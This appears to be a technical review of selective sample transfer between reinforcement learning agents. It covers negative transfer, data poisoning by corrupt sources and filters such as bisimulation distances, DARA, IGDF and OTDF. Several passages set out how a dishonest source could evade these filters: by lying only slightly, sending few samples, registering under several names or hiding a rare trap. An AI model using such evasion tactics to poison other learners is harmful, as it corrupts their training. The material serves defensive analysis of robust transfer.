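# Selective Transfer of Experience Samples Between Learning Agents, and the Exclusion of Untrustworthy Sources

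## What agents transfer and how a sample can mislead

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. This takes time, and some trials are expensive or dangerous. In *Transfer from Multiple MDPs*, Lazaric and Restelli (2011) name robots and systems that deal with people as cases where an agent often cannot practise long enough to learn the task from its own trials. Other agents may already have recorded thousands of steps in similar surroundings, and such an agent can add their records to its own training data.

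The target agent receives the records, and a source agent, or source, supplies them. Borrowed records can save the target a great deal of practice, but they can also leave it worse off than if it had learned alone, either because the source worked in a different environment or because somebody tampered with the source. Selective transfer means trying to keep the useful records and reject the rest.

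### The sample and what a learner does with it

Researchers usually model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) includes in this model a set of states, a set of actions, the states in which an episode can start, a reward function, a discount factor γ, and the dynamics. The dynamics are the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

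One step of experience fits into four entries, (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. This is a sample, which the literature also calls an instance. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return that the agent expects from taking the action there and continuing afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, improves its estimate of the Q-value with each sample by means of the Bellman update:

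Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket compares the old estimate with a new one, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A false r or a false s′ therefore shifts Q(s, a) directly. The error also spreads, because the estimate for s goes into the estimates for every state from which the agent can reach s.

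The update works the same way regardless of which agent took the step. Many deep reinforcement learning agents keep their samples in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it for training. Borrowed samples can go into the same buffer. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded samples and cannot interact further with the environment, so it cannot test a doubtful action.

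### Policies, representations and instances

A source can transfer policies or network parameters instead of samples. In policy transfer, the target receives one or more finished policies and builds its own from them. In *FAST* (2025), for example, the agent keeps a repository of pretrained policies and picks the one whose task most resembles the new task. Parameter transfer, a related method, copies the numbers inside a trained network. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) copies the first layer of the critic networks, which estimate Q-values, from one robot task to another. The paper warns that inputs with the same meaning do not guarantee a benefit once the geometry of the obstacles changes.

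In representation transfer, the source agent passes on an abstraction of what it learned, such as a value function or a compact set of features for describing states, and the target agent fits this abstraction to its own task. In instance transfer, the source passes on the samples themselves. *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* (2021) formally defines the transferred knowledge as a subset of the source's data in instance transfer and a subset of its learned parameters in parameter transfer. An instance-transfer algorithm therefore produces a model from source and target data, without using the source's own model.

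Samples are attractive mainly because the source can produce them with any algorithm and internal representation. Taylor, Jong and Stone (2008), in *Transferring Instances for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is possible because every reinforcement learning algorithm has to interact with its task and collect experience. The source and target don't need the same network architecture, but they do need a common description of states and actions, or a translation between their two descriptions. Taylor and colleagues used such a translation to move samples from a simulated car on a curve, with two state variables and three actions, to a car on a surface, with four state variables and five actions.

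The other advantage of samples is that the target can decide how to use them after receiving them. It can give a sample less weight, use it only where its own data run short, or discard it. In *REPAINT*, Tao, Genc and colleagues (2021) generate samples by following a teacher's policy, recompute the rewards with the target's own reward function, and discard the samples expected to help little on the new task. If a source turns out to be corrupt, the target can delete that source's samples and retrain. There is no equally simple way to remove one bad contributor's influence from copied weights. However, samples expose the source's raw data. In *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) mention privacy as a reason why some data holders release a pretrained model instead.

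### Negative transfer and its two causes

Negative transfer is transfer that leaves the target worse off than learning alone. To measure it, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, require running the same algorithm with and without the source data. The negative transfer gap is the expected error with the source data minus the expected error without it, so a positive gap means that the source data did harm. If the transfer algorithm were compared instead with the best possible algorithm that uses only target data, a loss might come from the change of algorithm rather than from the source data.

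Wang and colleagues worked with image classifiers, but the definition also applies to reinforcement learning if return replaces error. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also counts transfer as negative if it slows the target's learning, even if the target eventually succeeds. Whether transfer counts as negative can therefore depend on the measure used. Zhu and colleagues list several measures, including the agent's performance at the start of training and at the end, and a borrowed data set could raise the first while lowering the second.

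A sample can mislead because of mismatch, a difference between the source's environment and the target's that involves no deception. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Two versions of the task may differ in the positions the runner can take, the forces its joints can apply, the reward for speed, the physical laws, the starting posture, or the number of steps allowed. Any of these differences can make an accurate sample from one version misleading in the other. A sample can also mislead if the environment has changed since the source recorded it.

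*Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) tests transfer from sources that differ from the target but contain no falsified data. The experiment uses FrozenLake, a small grid world of slippery ice, with three sources whose dynamics lie at total variation distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 from the target's. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) The researchers included the source at 0.3 because it might cause negative transfer. Their algorithm that relies on the most informative source avoided negative transfer over ten random seeds, with ten evaluation episodes each.

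The other cause is corruption, where an adversary has altered the source's samples or its policy. Altering training data to change what a learner does is called poisoning. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues treat such attacks as a neighbouring field and note that insecure source data or models can reduce the target's performance, causing negative transfer. Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues (2024) make this link central in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments*, where roadside units refuse samples from units they do not trust.

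The two causes, mismatch and corruption, look alike statistically. Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to divergence between the source's distribution and the target's, and a poisoned data set also has the wrong distribution. But a mismatch, such as a wet floor where the source robot works, does not change in response to the target's rule for accepting samples. An adversary can study that rule, place false samples in the one state where a mistake does the most harm, and arrange for several sources to supply matching false samples. Experiments in which a method copes with mismatched sources therefore don't show that it can cope with corrupted ones. A mismatched source may also be worth keeping in part, because a robot that works on a wet floor can still supply good samples about how its arm behaves.

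### One robot and five sources

In this invented example, a robot estimates how often the action of driving up a short ramp succeeds. The true rate is 0.80, and eight of the robot's own ten attempts have succeeded. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, and the episode ends after one attempt. The action's Q-value is therefore its success rate, and the Bellman update with a learning rate of 1/n on the nth sample reduces to a running average. Five sources offer records of the same action. The robot receives the numbers in the table but not the descriptions.

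| Origin of the samples | Description | Samples | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own trials | | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Source A | honest, same environment | 100 | 79 | 0.79 |
| Source B | honest, wet floor | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |
| Source C | crude liar | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Source D | careful liar | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Source E | honest, same environment | 100 | 82 | 0.82 |
| Everything pooled | | 810 | 334 | 0.41 |

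The robot's own estimate is exactly right, but the robot cannot tell. Ten trials give a standard error of about 0.13, and a robot with the same true rate would see seven or fewer successes in nearly a third of ten-trial sets. Adding only A and E would give it 169 successes in 210 trials, again 0.80, with a standard error below 0.03. Pooling everything gives 334/810, or 0.41, about half the true rate.

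Lazaric and Restelli explain this failure in general terms by analysing an algorithm that trains on all available samples at once. They show that it approximates the solution of an average environment, in which each task's rewards and dynamics are weighted by its share of the samples. C supplies 49 per cent of the robot's samples, so its made-up data has nearly half the weight in the robot's average ramp. Apart from constants and the error due to the limits of the chosen family of functions, their bound on the error in one round of learning behaves like √(d/L) plus a transfer error, where L is the number of pooled samples and d is the number of features. The transfer error measures how far the average environment is from the target's. A learner that uses only its own N samples has no transfer error, but its estimation error behaves like √(d/N), which is much larger when N is small. Pooling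 is worthwhile when it reduces the estimation error by more than the transfer error it adds. Errors from bad sources can also cancel out. For example, equal numbers of samples from sources at 0.70 and 0.90 would average to the right answer. Here B, C and D all err on the low side, so their errors don't cancel.

Whether a source does harm also depends on how much the target already knows. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent with almost no data of its own has little to lose from transfer, while an agent with plenty can be harmed by a source that differs only slightly. Suppose the lying source D's reports look like those of an action that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. When the robot has ten trials of its own, pooling them with D's reports lowers its typical error (root mean square) from 0.13 to 0.10. When it has a hundred, pooling raises the error from 0.04 to 0.06. Pooling the robot's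 ten trials with reports from the honest source B raises the error from 0.13 to 0.23. Neither a drop nor a gain in performance therefore proves whether a source told the truth.

### What an adversary can do

A claim that a filter is safe means little unless its designer says what the adversary can do. Five questions cover most of what the designer should say.

- Which entries of a sample can the source falsify?
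- How many samples can it send?
- Do corrupted sources collude?
- Does the adversary know the filter?
- What can the target check for itself?

An adversary can harm a learner by changing only the reward entries of its samples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with a fixed batch of samples, a fraction ε of which an adversary can change arbitrarily. They consider linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and dynamics are linear functions of d features. They prove that, whatever algorithm the learner uses, its policy in the worst case falls short of the best one by an amount at least of order dε, even if the adversary changes only rewards.

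A source can also mislead the target by falsifying the next state, even if the reward it reports is accurate. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and an action leads to a dead end worth 0, but the source reports a next state that the target values at 10. The discounted next-state value in the Bellman update then becomes 9 instead of 0. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) assumes an adversary that sees the state and action and then alters the probabilities of the next state, but cannot cause a transition that the true dynamics rule out. A test for impossible transitions would therefore not detect this adversary. A source that supplies only a policy, which the target runs in its own environment, has much less room to mislead, because it influences which actions the samples describe while the environment supplies the rewards and next states.

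Researchers measure the amount of corruption in ways that do not translate directly into one another. Zhang and colleagues count the fraction of altered samples. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) allows the adversary to alter every sample but limits the total alteration, ζ. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts the fraction of adversarial agents and allows each of them to send a batch of any size. In the example, C and D are only two of the five sources, but they supply 500 of the 810 samples. A guarantee could therefore apply to the robot if it assumes that most agents are honest, but not if it assumes that most samples are.

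The choice of measure also determines whether more data helps. In the linear case, the error from corruption in Ye and Yang's analysis is of order ζd/n for n episodes, so the effect of a fixed total of corruption shrinks as honest data accumulate. If the corruption grows along with the data, as it does when a corrupted source keeps reporting, more data does not reduce this error. Both analyses rely on a corruption level that a real target rarely knows. Ye and Yang assume that the learner knows ζ, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε when the data do not cover all relevant states and actions.

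Collusion matters most to a target that compares its sources with one another. The adversarial agents in Chen and colleagues' work are Byzantine, meaning that they may report anything and coordinate their reports. C and D in the example do not coordinate, and their figures of 0.10 and 0.70 differ from each other and from the true value. If C instead registered as four agents with 100 samples each, all reporting 0.10, five of the eight sources would be lying, and the most common answer would be C's false figure of 0.10.

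An adversary that knows the acceptance rule can report the most harmful figure that still passes. A crude lie, such as a success rate of 0.10, is far out of line with the robot's eight successes in ten trials. A report of 0.70 is not, since the robot's own ten trials could easily have come out at 0.70 by chance. A rule with wide tolerance gives the adversary more room, but a tighter one risks rejecting honest sources, whose figures also vary by chance. A and E, for example, are in the same environment and differ by 0.03.

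To guard against misleading samples, the target has a few resources that no source can alter. Its own samples are genuine, but it sought help because it had so few. It can use its own reward function to recompute the reward in each transferred sample, as Tao and colleagues do. This removes false rewards but relies on the recorded states being true. The target can also run a source's policy for a few episodes and measure the return. However, these trials use up interaction with the environment, which transfer is meant to reduce, and Zhu and colleagues note that in fields such as driving and health a wrong decision may be too harmful to risk.

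Someone building or auditing such a system can make the decisions in roughly this order. The first is how closely each source's environment resembles the target's, because almost any collection of sources has honest differences, even if it has no adversary. The next is how to choose and weight individual samples and, if the sources are still learning, when to share them. The builder then checks for corruption by running source policies in the target's environment and comparing the sources with one another. Some false samples will still pass, so the builder also needs to limit the harm they can do and test the whole filter against an adversary that knows how it works. Agents built on language models, which pass one another written notes instead of numerical samples, face these decisions in a different form.

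## Judging how similar a source environment is to the target's

Before it accepts any samples, the target agent needs to know whether a source works in a similar environment. In *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, Visús, García and Fernández (2021) consider two tasks more similar the more the source task improves learning in the target task. The target can measure this improvement only after the transfer, so to choose a source beforehand, it has to compute something else that predicts the benefit.

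In their survey (journal version 2022), Visús and colleagues sort similarity measures into two groups. Model-based measures compare parts of the two decision processes, such as their dynamics and rewards. The target can compute them before transfer, but it has to know a good deal about both environments. Performance-based measures compare what agents learn or the rewards they earn in the two environments. They require less prior knowledge, but the target must run at least part of the transfer to obtain them. Both kinds rank sources, but Visús and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee that the source a model-based measure ranks highest is similar enough to help.

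### How many trials of its own the target needs

The simplest model-based comparison on the ramp from the previous section sets the robot's own success rate against the rate in each source's report. Suppose that the robot observes a rate of 0.80 in n trials and a source reports a rate of p in m samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√[ 0.80 × 0.20 / n + p(1 − p) / m ]

A common rule of thumb is to treat a gap of two standard errors as real. The table shows the results of this rule for the five sources, assuming their observed rates equal the stated ones.

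| Source | Gap from 0.80 | Gap in standard errors, with 10 own trials | Own trials needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest, same environment) | 0.01 | 0.1 | no number is enough |
| B (honest, wet floor) | 0.25 | 1.8 | about 13 |
| C (crude liar) | 0.70 | 5.5 | about 2 |
| D (careful liar) | 0.10 | 0.7 | about 400 |
| E (honest, same environment) | 0.02 | 0.2 | no number is enough |

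As the target collects more trials of its own, it can judge sources better but has less need of their samples. With ten trials, the robot can detect only C. It needs about 13 to distinguish B's wet floor from its own ramp, and about 400 to detect D. After 400 trials, its own estimate has a standard error of 0.02, and adding all 200 honest samples from A and E would only reduce this to 0.016.

These figures are optimistic. Observed rates vary randomly around the true ones, so a source whose true gap is exactly two standard errors passes about half the time. An honest source in an identical environment fails about one test in twenty, so a robot that tested a thousand state-action pairs would get about fifty false alarms from it.

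Catching a dishonest source also depends on how many samples it sends. Most of the remaining uncertainty about D comes from D's own hundred samples. If D sent a thousand, the robot would need only about 70 trials to catch it, but if D sent 84 or fewer, no number of trials would be enough. A dishonest source can therefore avoid detection by sending few samples. It does less damage that way, unless it registers under several names and sends a few samples under each.

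The ramp also involves only one action in one state. In a realistic environment, the target visits most states once or never, so it cannot compare rates state by state and has to use data from similar states. The measures below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Distances between decision processes

The oldest idea here is bisimulation, a form of exact equivalence. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns and Panangaden (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, note that this is awkward in practice because the probabilities must agree exactly. A success rate of 0.79 instead of 0.80 would be enough to break the equivalence. They replace it with a distance that grows gradually as the states diverge. One common form is

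d(s, t) = max over a of { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W[P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)] }

Here s can be a state in the source's environment and t a state in the target's. W is the least work needed to turn one distribution of next states into the other, where moving probability between two states takes work equal to the amount moved times their distance d. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, an algorithm starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle. On the ramp every attempt ends the episode, so the distance between the robot's starting state and B's is just the difference in expected reward, 0.25.

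The best achievable returns from the two states differ by at most this distance, d. To compute it, the target needs the full dynamics and rewards of both environments and the same set of actions in each, though a related method based on homomorphisms relaxes the condition on actions. The target must also combine the distances between states into one distance between environments. Visús and colleagues warn that a plain average may be inappropriate and mention the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state to the nearest state in the other environment. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describes the distance as demanding to compute and dependent on a table of all states. He offers a sampling method and a learned approximation, both for deterministic environments. More recent work includes *A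 Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

Some model-based measures require less computation and cover only part of the process. Visús and colleagues describe one in which the target trains a model on its own samples to predict the next state, then averages the distance between the model's predictions and the next states in the source's samples. Another measure is the mean squared difference between two reward functions. A third, compliance, is the average probability that the source's environment would generate the target's samples.

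A target rarely knows a source's true dynamics and must estimate them from the source's samples, so all these distances depend on what the source reports. A source could submit accurate samples for the comparison and false ones for training. The target should therefore compute the distance on the same samples it intends to train on.

### Domain classifiers

Instead of estimating the dynamics, the target can train a classifier to guess which environment a recorded step came from. If the classifier cannot tell, the environments are probably similar. DARA, a method from 2022 that Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use as a baseline, trains two such classifiers. One receives the state, the action and the next state, and the other receives only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule their outputs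 give the ratio of the two dynamics:

log [P_target(s′ | s, a) / P_source(s′ | s, a)] = log [p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′)] − log [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)]

The subtraction matters because a source may have visited different places from the target. If B drives up the ramp far more often than the robot does, a classifier could recognise B's samples from that habit alone. After the subtraction, only the difference in what happens next remains. DARA uses the result to reduce the rewards of source samples that are unlikely in the target's environment.

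With perfect classifiers, a failed attempt in B's records would score log(0.20/0.45), or −0.81, and a successful one log(0.80/0.55), or +0.37. Yet B reported both accurately, and both outcomes happen on the robot's own ramp. When outcomes are random, only their frequencies, not the score of a single sample, can show whether a source is honest or well matched.

Wen and colleagues object that the logarithm has no lower limit. If the target's environment almost never produces the recorded next state, the score approaches minus infinity, and a few such samples can dominate training. The classifiers also learn from the source's samples, so a lying source can influence them. If the target trains one pair of classifiers on all sources together, a liar that reports only successes may push the pooled success rate above 0.80, and honest successes from A and E then start to count as suspicious. Training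 a separate pair for each source prevents this but leaves each pair with less data.

### Contrastive scores

Wen and colleagues propose a score that stays within fixed limits. Their method, Info-Gap Data Filtering (IGDF), trains two neural networks. The first, φ, turns a state and an action into a vector, and the second, ψ, does the same for a next state. The score of a step is

h(s, a, s′) = exp[ φ(s, a) · ψ(s′) ]

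Both vectors have length 1, so the score lies between 1/e and e, about 0.37 and 2.72. The networks learn through contrastive training to separate correct pairs from incorrect ones. Correct pairs are steps from the target's own data, while incorrect pairs combine a state and action from the target's data with a next state from the source's data. A high score then means that the next state is a plausible continuation in the target's environment. IGDF ranks each batch of source samples by score, keeps a fixed top fraction and gives higher-scoring samples more weight.

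The theory behind the score concerns mutual information, here the amount that a state and action reveal about the next state. Wen and colleagues show that their training objective estimates the difference in mutual information between the two environments. They also prove that, for source samples, this difference equals the divergence between the states that the two agents visit minus the divergence between the two dynamics. The first term keeps the measure from becoming infinite, but it can also hide a mismatch, because the difference is zero when the two divergences are equal, even if the dynamics differ. Wen and colleagues also assume that the same behaviour policy collected both data sets, which a target cannot enforce when it does not control the source.

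The method may also be weak against a source that lies carefully. The incorrect pairs join a state to a next state from elsewhere in the source's data, and most are probably wildly wrong. The networks can learn to reject them without learning the target's dynamics precisely, so a next state that is only slightly false could still score well.

### Optimal transport

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*, avoid training a network for the comparison. Their method is Optimal Transport Data Filtering (OTDF). It joins the state, action and next state of each sample into one vector, so that each data set becomes a cloud of points. It then looks for the cheapest way to move one cloud onto the other. Every source point carries an equal share of the total mass, every target point receives an equal share, and the cost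 of a move depends on the distance. In symbols, the method chooses shares μ(i, j) to minimise

Σ C(uᵢ, vⱼ) μ(i, j)

where uᵢ is a source point, vⱼ a target point and C the cost between them. The solution matches every source point with one or more target points. A source sample's score is minus the cost of its own matches, so a sample that must travel far gets a low score. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this a compatibility score. With about 5,000 target samples, the computation takes less than five minutes for a million source samples. By default OTDF then keeps the best-scoring 80 per cent of each batch and gives closer samples more weight.

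Lyu and colleagues argue that this makes the selection reliable whatever the size of the target's data set. It avoids overfitting a network, but it cannot remove chance variation in the target's own samples. If a success and a failure on the ramp lie one unit apart, the transport cost equals the gap between the source's and the target's success rates. With eight successes in the robot's ten trials, the cost is 0.01 for A and 0.10 for D. If the robot had happened to succeed seven times, the cost would be 0.09 for A and zero for D, and D, the dishonest source, would look like the better match.

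Discarding a fixed fraction can also leave many false samples in place. The five sources supply 800 samples, so discarding 20 per cent removes 160. Even if all 160 came from C, 240 of its false samples would remain.

IGDF and OTDF both assume that the source and target share one reward function, and they score only the state, action and next state. A source that recorded its steps accurately could therefore falsify every reward without lowering its similarity score. The target can correct for this by recomputing the rewards, as Tao and colleagues do.

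### How the learned and geometric measures perform

Wen et al. and Lyu et al. both tested their methods on simulated walking and running robots, changing the body, joints or gravity in one of the two environments. The table gives the average score per task, calculated from their totals, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert one. Pooling means training the same base algorithm on all the data without a filter.

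| Difference between environments | Target data | Pooling | Classifiers (DARA) | Contrastive (IGDF) | Transport (OTDF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass (Wen and colleagues) | 10% of the usual set | 39 | 61 | 71 | – |
| Joint noise (Wen and colleagues) | 10% of the usual set | 42 | 68 | 73 | – |
| Broken thigh (Wen and colleagues) | 10% of the usual set | 51 | 37 | 60 | – |
| Body shape (Wen and colleagues) | 10% of the usual set | 48 | 26 | 58 | – |
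| Body shape (Lyu and colleagues) | about 5,000 steps | 22 | 23 | 22 | 35 |
| Gravity (Lyu and colleagues) | about 5,000 steps | 23 | 24 | 22 | 32 |

The two papers use different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Classifiers helped when the environments differed moderately but did worse than no filter when the robot had a broken thigh or a different body shape. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the unbounded score. Their own method beat pooling in all four settings they tested. With only 5,000 target steps, though, both their method and the classifiers lost their advantage. Lyu and colleagues think such methods cannot train their networks properly on so little data.

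OTDF's lead in the last two rows is large, but not all of it comes from measuring distance. The method also penalizes the learned policy for straying from the actions in the target's data, and it performed worse without this penalty. The lead is also uneven, with OTDF scoring below plain pooling on eight of the nine tasks that used a one-legged hopping robot of a different shape. None of these experiments included a source that deliberately supplied false data.

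### Work on scarce target data

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose ways to get more from a small target data set. *DmC* (2025) estimates the divergence from nearest neighbours, so a source sample counts as close if the target's data contain similar samples. This needs no trained network, and the paper presents it as less computationally demanding and more scalable than solving a transport problem over both data sets. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assesses similarity locally, since two environments may agree in some regions and differ in others.

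*Transport or Discard*, a 2026 conference paper, criticises both transport and nearest-neighbour filters for only ranking samples relative to one another. A filter that keeps the top 80 per cent will do so even if every sample is useless, and the right cut-off depends on how much the environments overlap, which the target does not know. The paper's method, ROOT, relaxes the requirement that all source mass be transported. It can leave a sample unmatched at a penalty, and a sample's weight falls exponentially with its transport cost. It also allows for the uncertainty from having few target samples. On standard benchmarks, ROOT beat strong alternatives on most tasks without a threshold tuned for each one. It should work better than keeping a fixed fraction against a crude liar such as C, but it is unlikely to discard D's samples, because they are close to the target's.

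*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) addresses the risk that filtering samples by similarity discards useful ones, and it corrects some samples instead. Correction makes sense when the source and target environments simply differ, but if the source is corrupted, the target agent would be correcting data that someone designed to mislead it.

All these methods still compare a source with the samples the target already has. Where the target has no samples, which is where it most needs help, its similarity measure must extrapolate. An adversary that knows roughly where the target has been can report accurately there and lie elsewhere.

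### Return-based similarity

Other methods judge similarity by returns or by the values agents learn. The target can compare Q-values learned in the two environments, or measure how much a source improves its starting performance, its final performance or the time it needs to learn. Visús and colleagues call this improvement the reuse gain and consider it the best measure in principle, but it is usually known too late to guide the choice of source. Some methods instead estimate it during learning by using each source for a limited number of episodes in the target's environment and comparing the average rewards.

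Values can also help judge similarity without such trials. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) keeps source samples whose next states have about the same value as those expected in the target's environment. Its experiments with recorded source data allowed 100,000 steps of interaction with the target's environment, far more than many targets could collect.

Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why similarity between single steps can mislead. For example, two jumping robots may lift a leg to the same height and angle, but the one with a light upper body lands safely while the heavier one falls a few steps later. For each source sample, Liu and Long compute the Bellman target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) twice, once with the recorded reward and next state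 and once with those predicted for the target's environment. The larger the difference, the less weight the sample gets. Because the comparison includes the reward, it can detect a false reward that IGDF and OTDF would miss.

The measure's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its predictor. Liu and Long prove that a sample's true mismatch is at most the measured mismatch plus (1 + γL)ε, where ε is the predictor's error and L limits how steeply the value function changes. They train the predictor on the source and target data together, then tune it on the target data alone. A small target data set can therefore leave ε large, and the first stage of training includes any corrupted source data.

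### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose that the target somehow knew the exact distance between the two dynamics. A standard result would then limit how differently any policy π performs in the two environments. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, state it for rewards between −r_max and r_max:

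|J_target(π) − J_source(π)| ≤ [ 2γ·r_max / (1 − γ)² ] × max TV[ P_source(· | s, a), P_target(· | s, a) ]

J is the policy's expected return, TV is total variation distance, and the maximum is over all states and actions. The bound is the product of three quantities. Returns lie between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so reaching a different next state changes the return by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ). In any one step, the two environments lead to different next states with probability at most TV. The discounted number of steps on which this can happen is γ/(1 − γ).

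With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, all returns lie between −100 and 100, so they can never differ by more than 200. A wrong next state changes the return by at most that much, and the discounted number of steps is 99, so a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.01 × 200 × 99 = 198. At a distance of 0.02, the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee that returns differ by at most 10, the distance would have to be at most about 0.0005. On the ramp, just estimating the success rate with a standard error that small takes 640,000 trials. The bound is a good reason to prefer sources with similar dynamics, but it can rarely be used to guarantee that a particular source is similar enough.

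Loose mathematics is only part of the explanation, because even a small distance between environments can do serious damage. A source might report that an agent earns 1 on every step forever, for a discounted return of 100. In the target's environment, the same action has a 1 per cent chance of dropping the agent into a pit, where it earns −1 on every step from then on. The transition probabilities differ by only 0.01, yet the agent's expected return falls to about 0.5. The target would need about 300 trials of its own for a 95 per cent chance of falling in even once, so an adversary who wanted to hide a trap would probably choose a difference this small.

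Lazaric and Restelli point out that two dynamics can be far apart in total variation and still give nearly the same average value for the next state. If one floor makes a robot drift left and another makes it drift right, the difference may not matter in an open room. The bound also uses the largest distance anywhere, even in states that a sensible policy never visits.

Another objection, from Qiao and colleagues, is that the bound compares one policy in two environments, so a policy that fails equally in both satisfies it perfectly. They therefore select source samples for the quality of the actions as well as for similar dynamics.

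The target may need outside knowledge to judge how similar a source is. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a target that explores its own environment while holding data from a source with different dynamics. The paper proves a hardness result for the general problem, then proves that source data saves samples when the target has prior information about how large the difference in dynamics is. An engineer may know, for example, that two robots are the same model and differ only in the floor beneath them. If this information comes from the source itself, the target has to trust the source before testing it.

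### More samples or closer sources

The choice of sources depends on sample count as well as similarity, because a dissimilar source with many samples can be more useful than a similar one with few. Lazaric and Restelli propose two algorithms that choose the mixture of sources to balance the estimation error against the transfer error of the average environment.

Best Average Transfer (BAT) chooses the mixing proportions that make the average environment behave most like the target's. It needs an auxiliary data set that records the results of the same actions in the same states for the target and every source. It uses this data to find the proportions that minimize the squared difference between the mixture's average Bellman target and the target task's. It repeats this in every round of learning, because a mixture that matches the target's rewards may not match its later values.

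In the experiment, an agent steps left or right along a line, with a 0.9 chance of moving in the intended direction. The target task gives a reward of 1 in two zones around −10 and 10. The first of four sources gives −5 in those zones and has steps twice as long, and the second gives 5 there. The third gives 1 in zones around −5 and 5, and the fourth gives −1 in those same inner zones. None of the four matches the target's rewards on its own. Pooling 10,000 samples in equal shares failed to produce a good policy because the average reward is zero everywhere. BAT's first mixture was roughly 20, 40, 20 and 20 per cent, which gives −5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.4 = 1 in the outer zones and zero in the inner ones, matching the target's reward. After a few rounds, BAT dropped the source with double steps, whose dynamics no longer fitted. It learned good policies even with a small auxiliary set.

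With four other sources, no mixture matched the target. BAT still helped when the target had few samples, but learning alone soon overtook it. Best Tradeoff Transfer (BTT) addresses this case and also allows for sources with limited data. It chooses the fraction βₘ of each source's Nₘ samples that minimises

estimated transfer error + τ √( d / Σ βₘNₘ )

where d is the number of features and τ sets how much weight the size of the data set receives. The second term favours large sets and the first favours a close match, so BTT may pass over a similar source with few samples for a group of rougher ones with many. In the experiment it used the sources heavily at first and reduced their share as the target's own samples accumulated. Lazaric and Restelli prove an error bound for BAT but none for BTT, and they tested both only on this simple line.

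Both algorithms assume honest sources. BAT can give a large share of the mixture to a source with badly wrong data because its errors offset those of another source, so a large share does not show that a source is trustworthy. BAT also sets the proportions from auxiliary samples and then trains on separate ones, so a source can keep its share by providing honest auxiliary samples while falsifying the training samples.

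## Choosing and weighting individual samples

Lazaric and Restelli's two algorithms determine how much data to take from each source. But a source can match the target in one part of its environment and differ in another, so it may also help to judge samples individually. The target can discard a sample, reweight it, or change part of it before use. The selection rules in this section all assume that sources report honestly and differ only in their environments, but the rules use different criteria for what makes a sample good.

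### Compliance and relevance

*Transfer of Samples in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lazaric, Restelli and Bonarini, 2008) gives an early rule. The target has t samples, and each source has a much larger number, m. The algorithm adds m − t source samples to the target's data, first deciding how many to take from each source and then which ones.

The algorithm borrows samples from each source in proportion to that source's compliance. To calculate compliance, it compares the outcome of each target sample with the outcomes of source samples that have similar states and actions. A kernel, a function that falls smoothly as distance grows, gives the closest samples the most influence. The algorithm compares rewards and changes of state. It uses changes of state rather than next states so that a source sample that starts slightly further left can still match if the movement is the same. It then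 multiplies the average agreement on movement by the average agreement on reward to estimate how likely the source's environment was to produce that target sample. The source's compliance is the mean of these estimates over all the target's samples.

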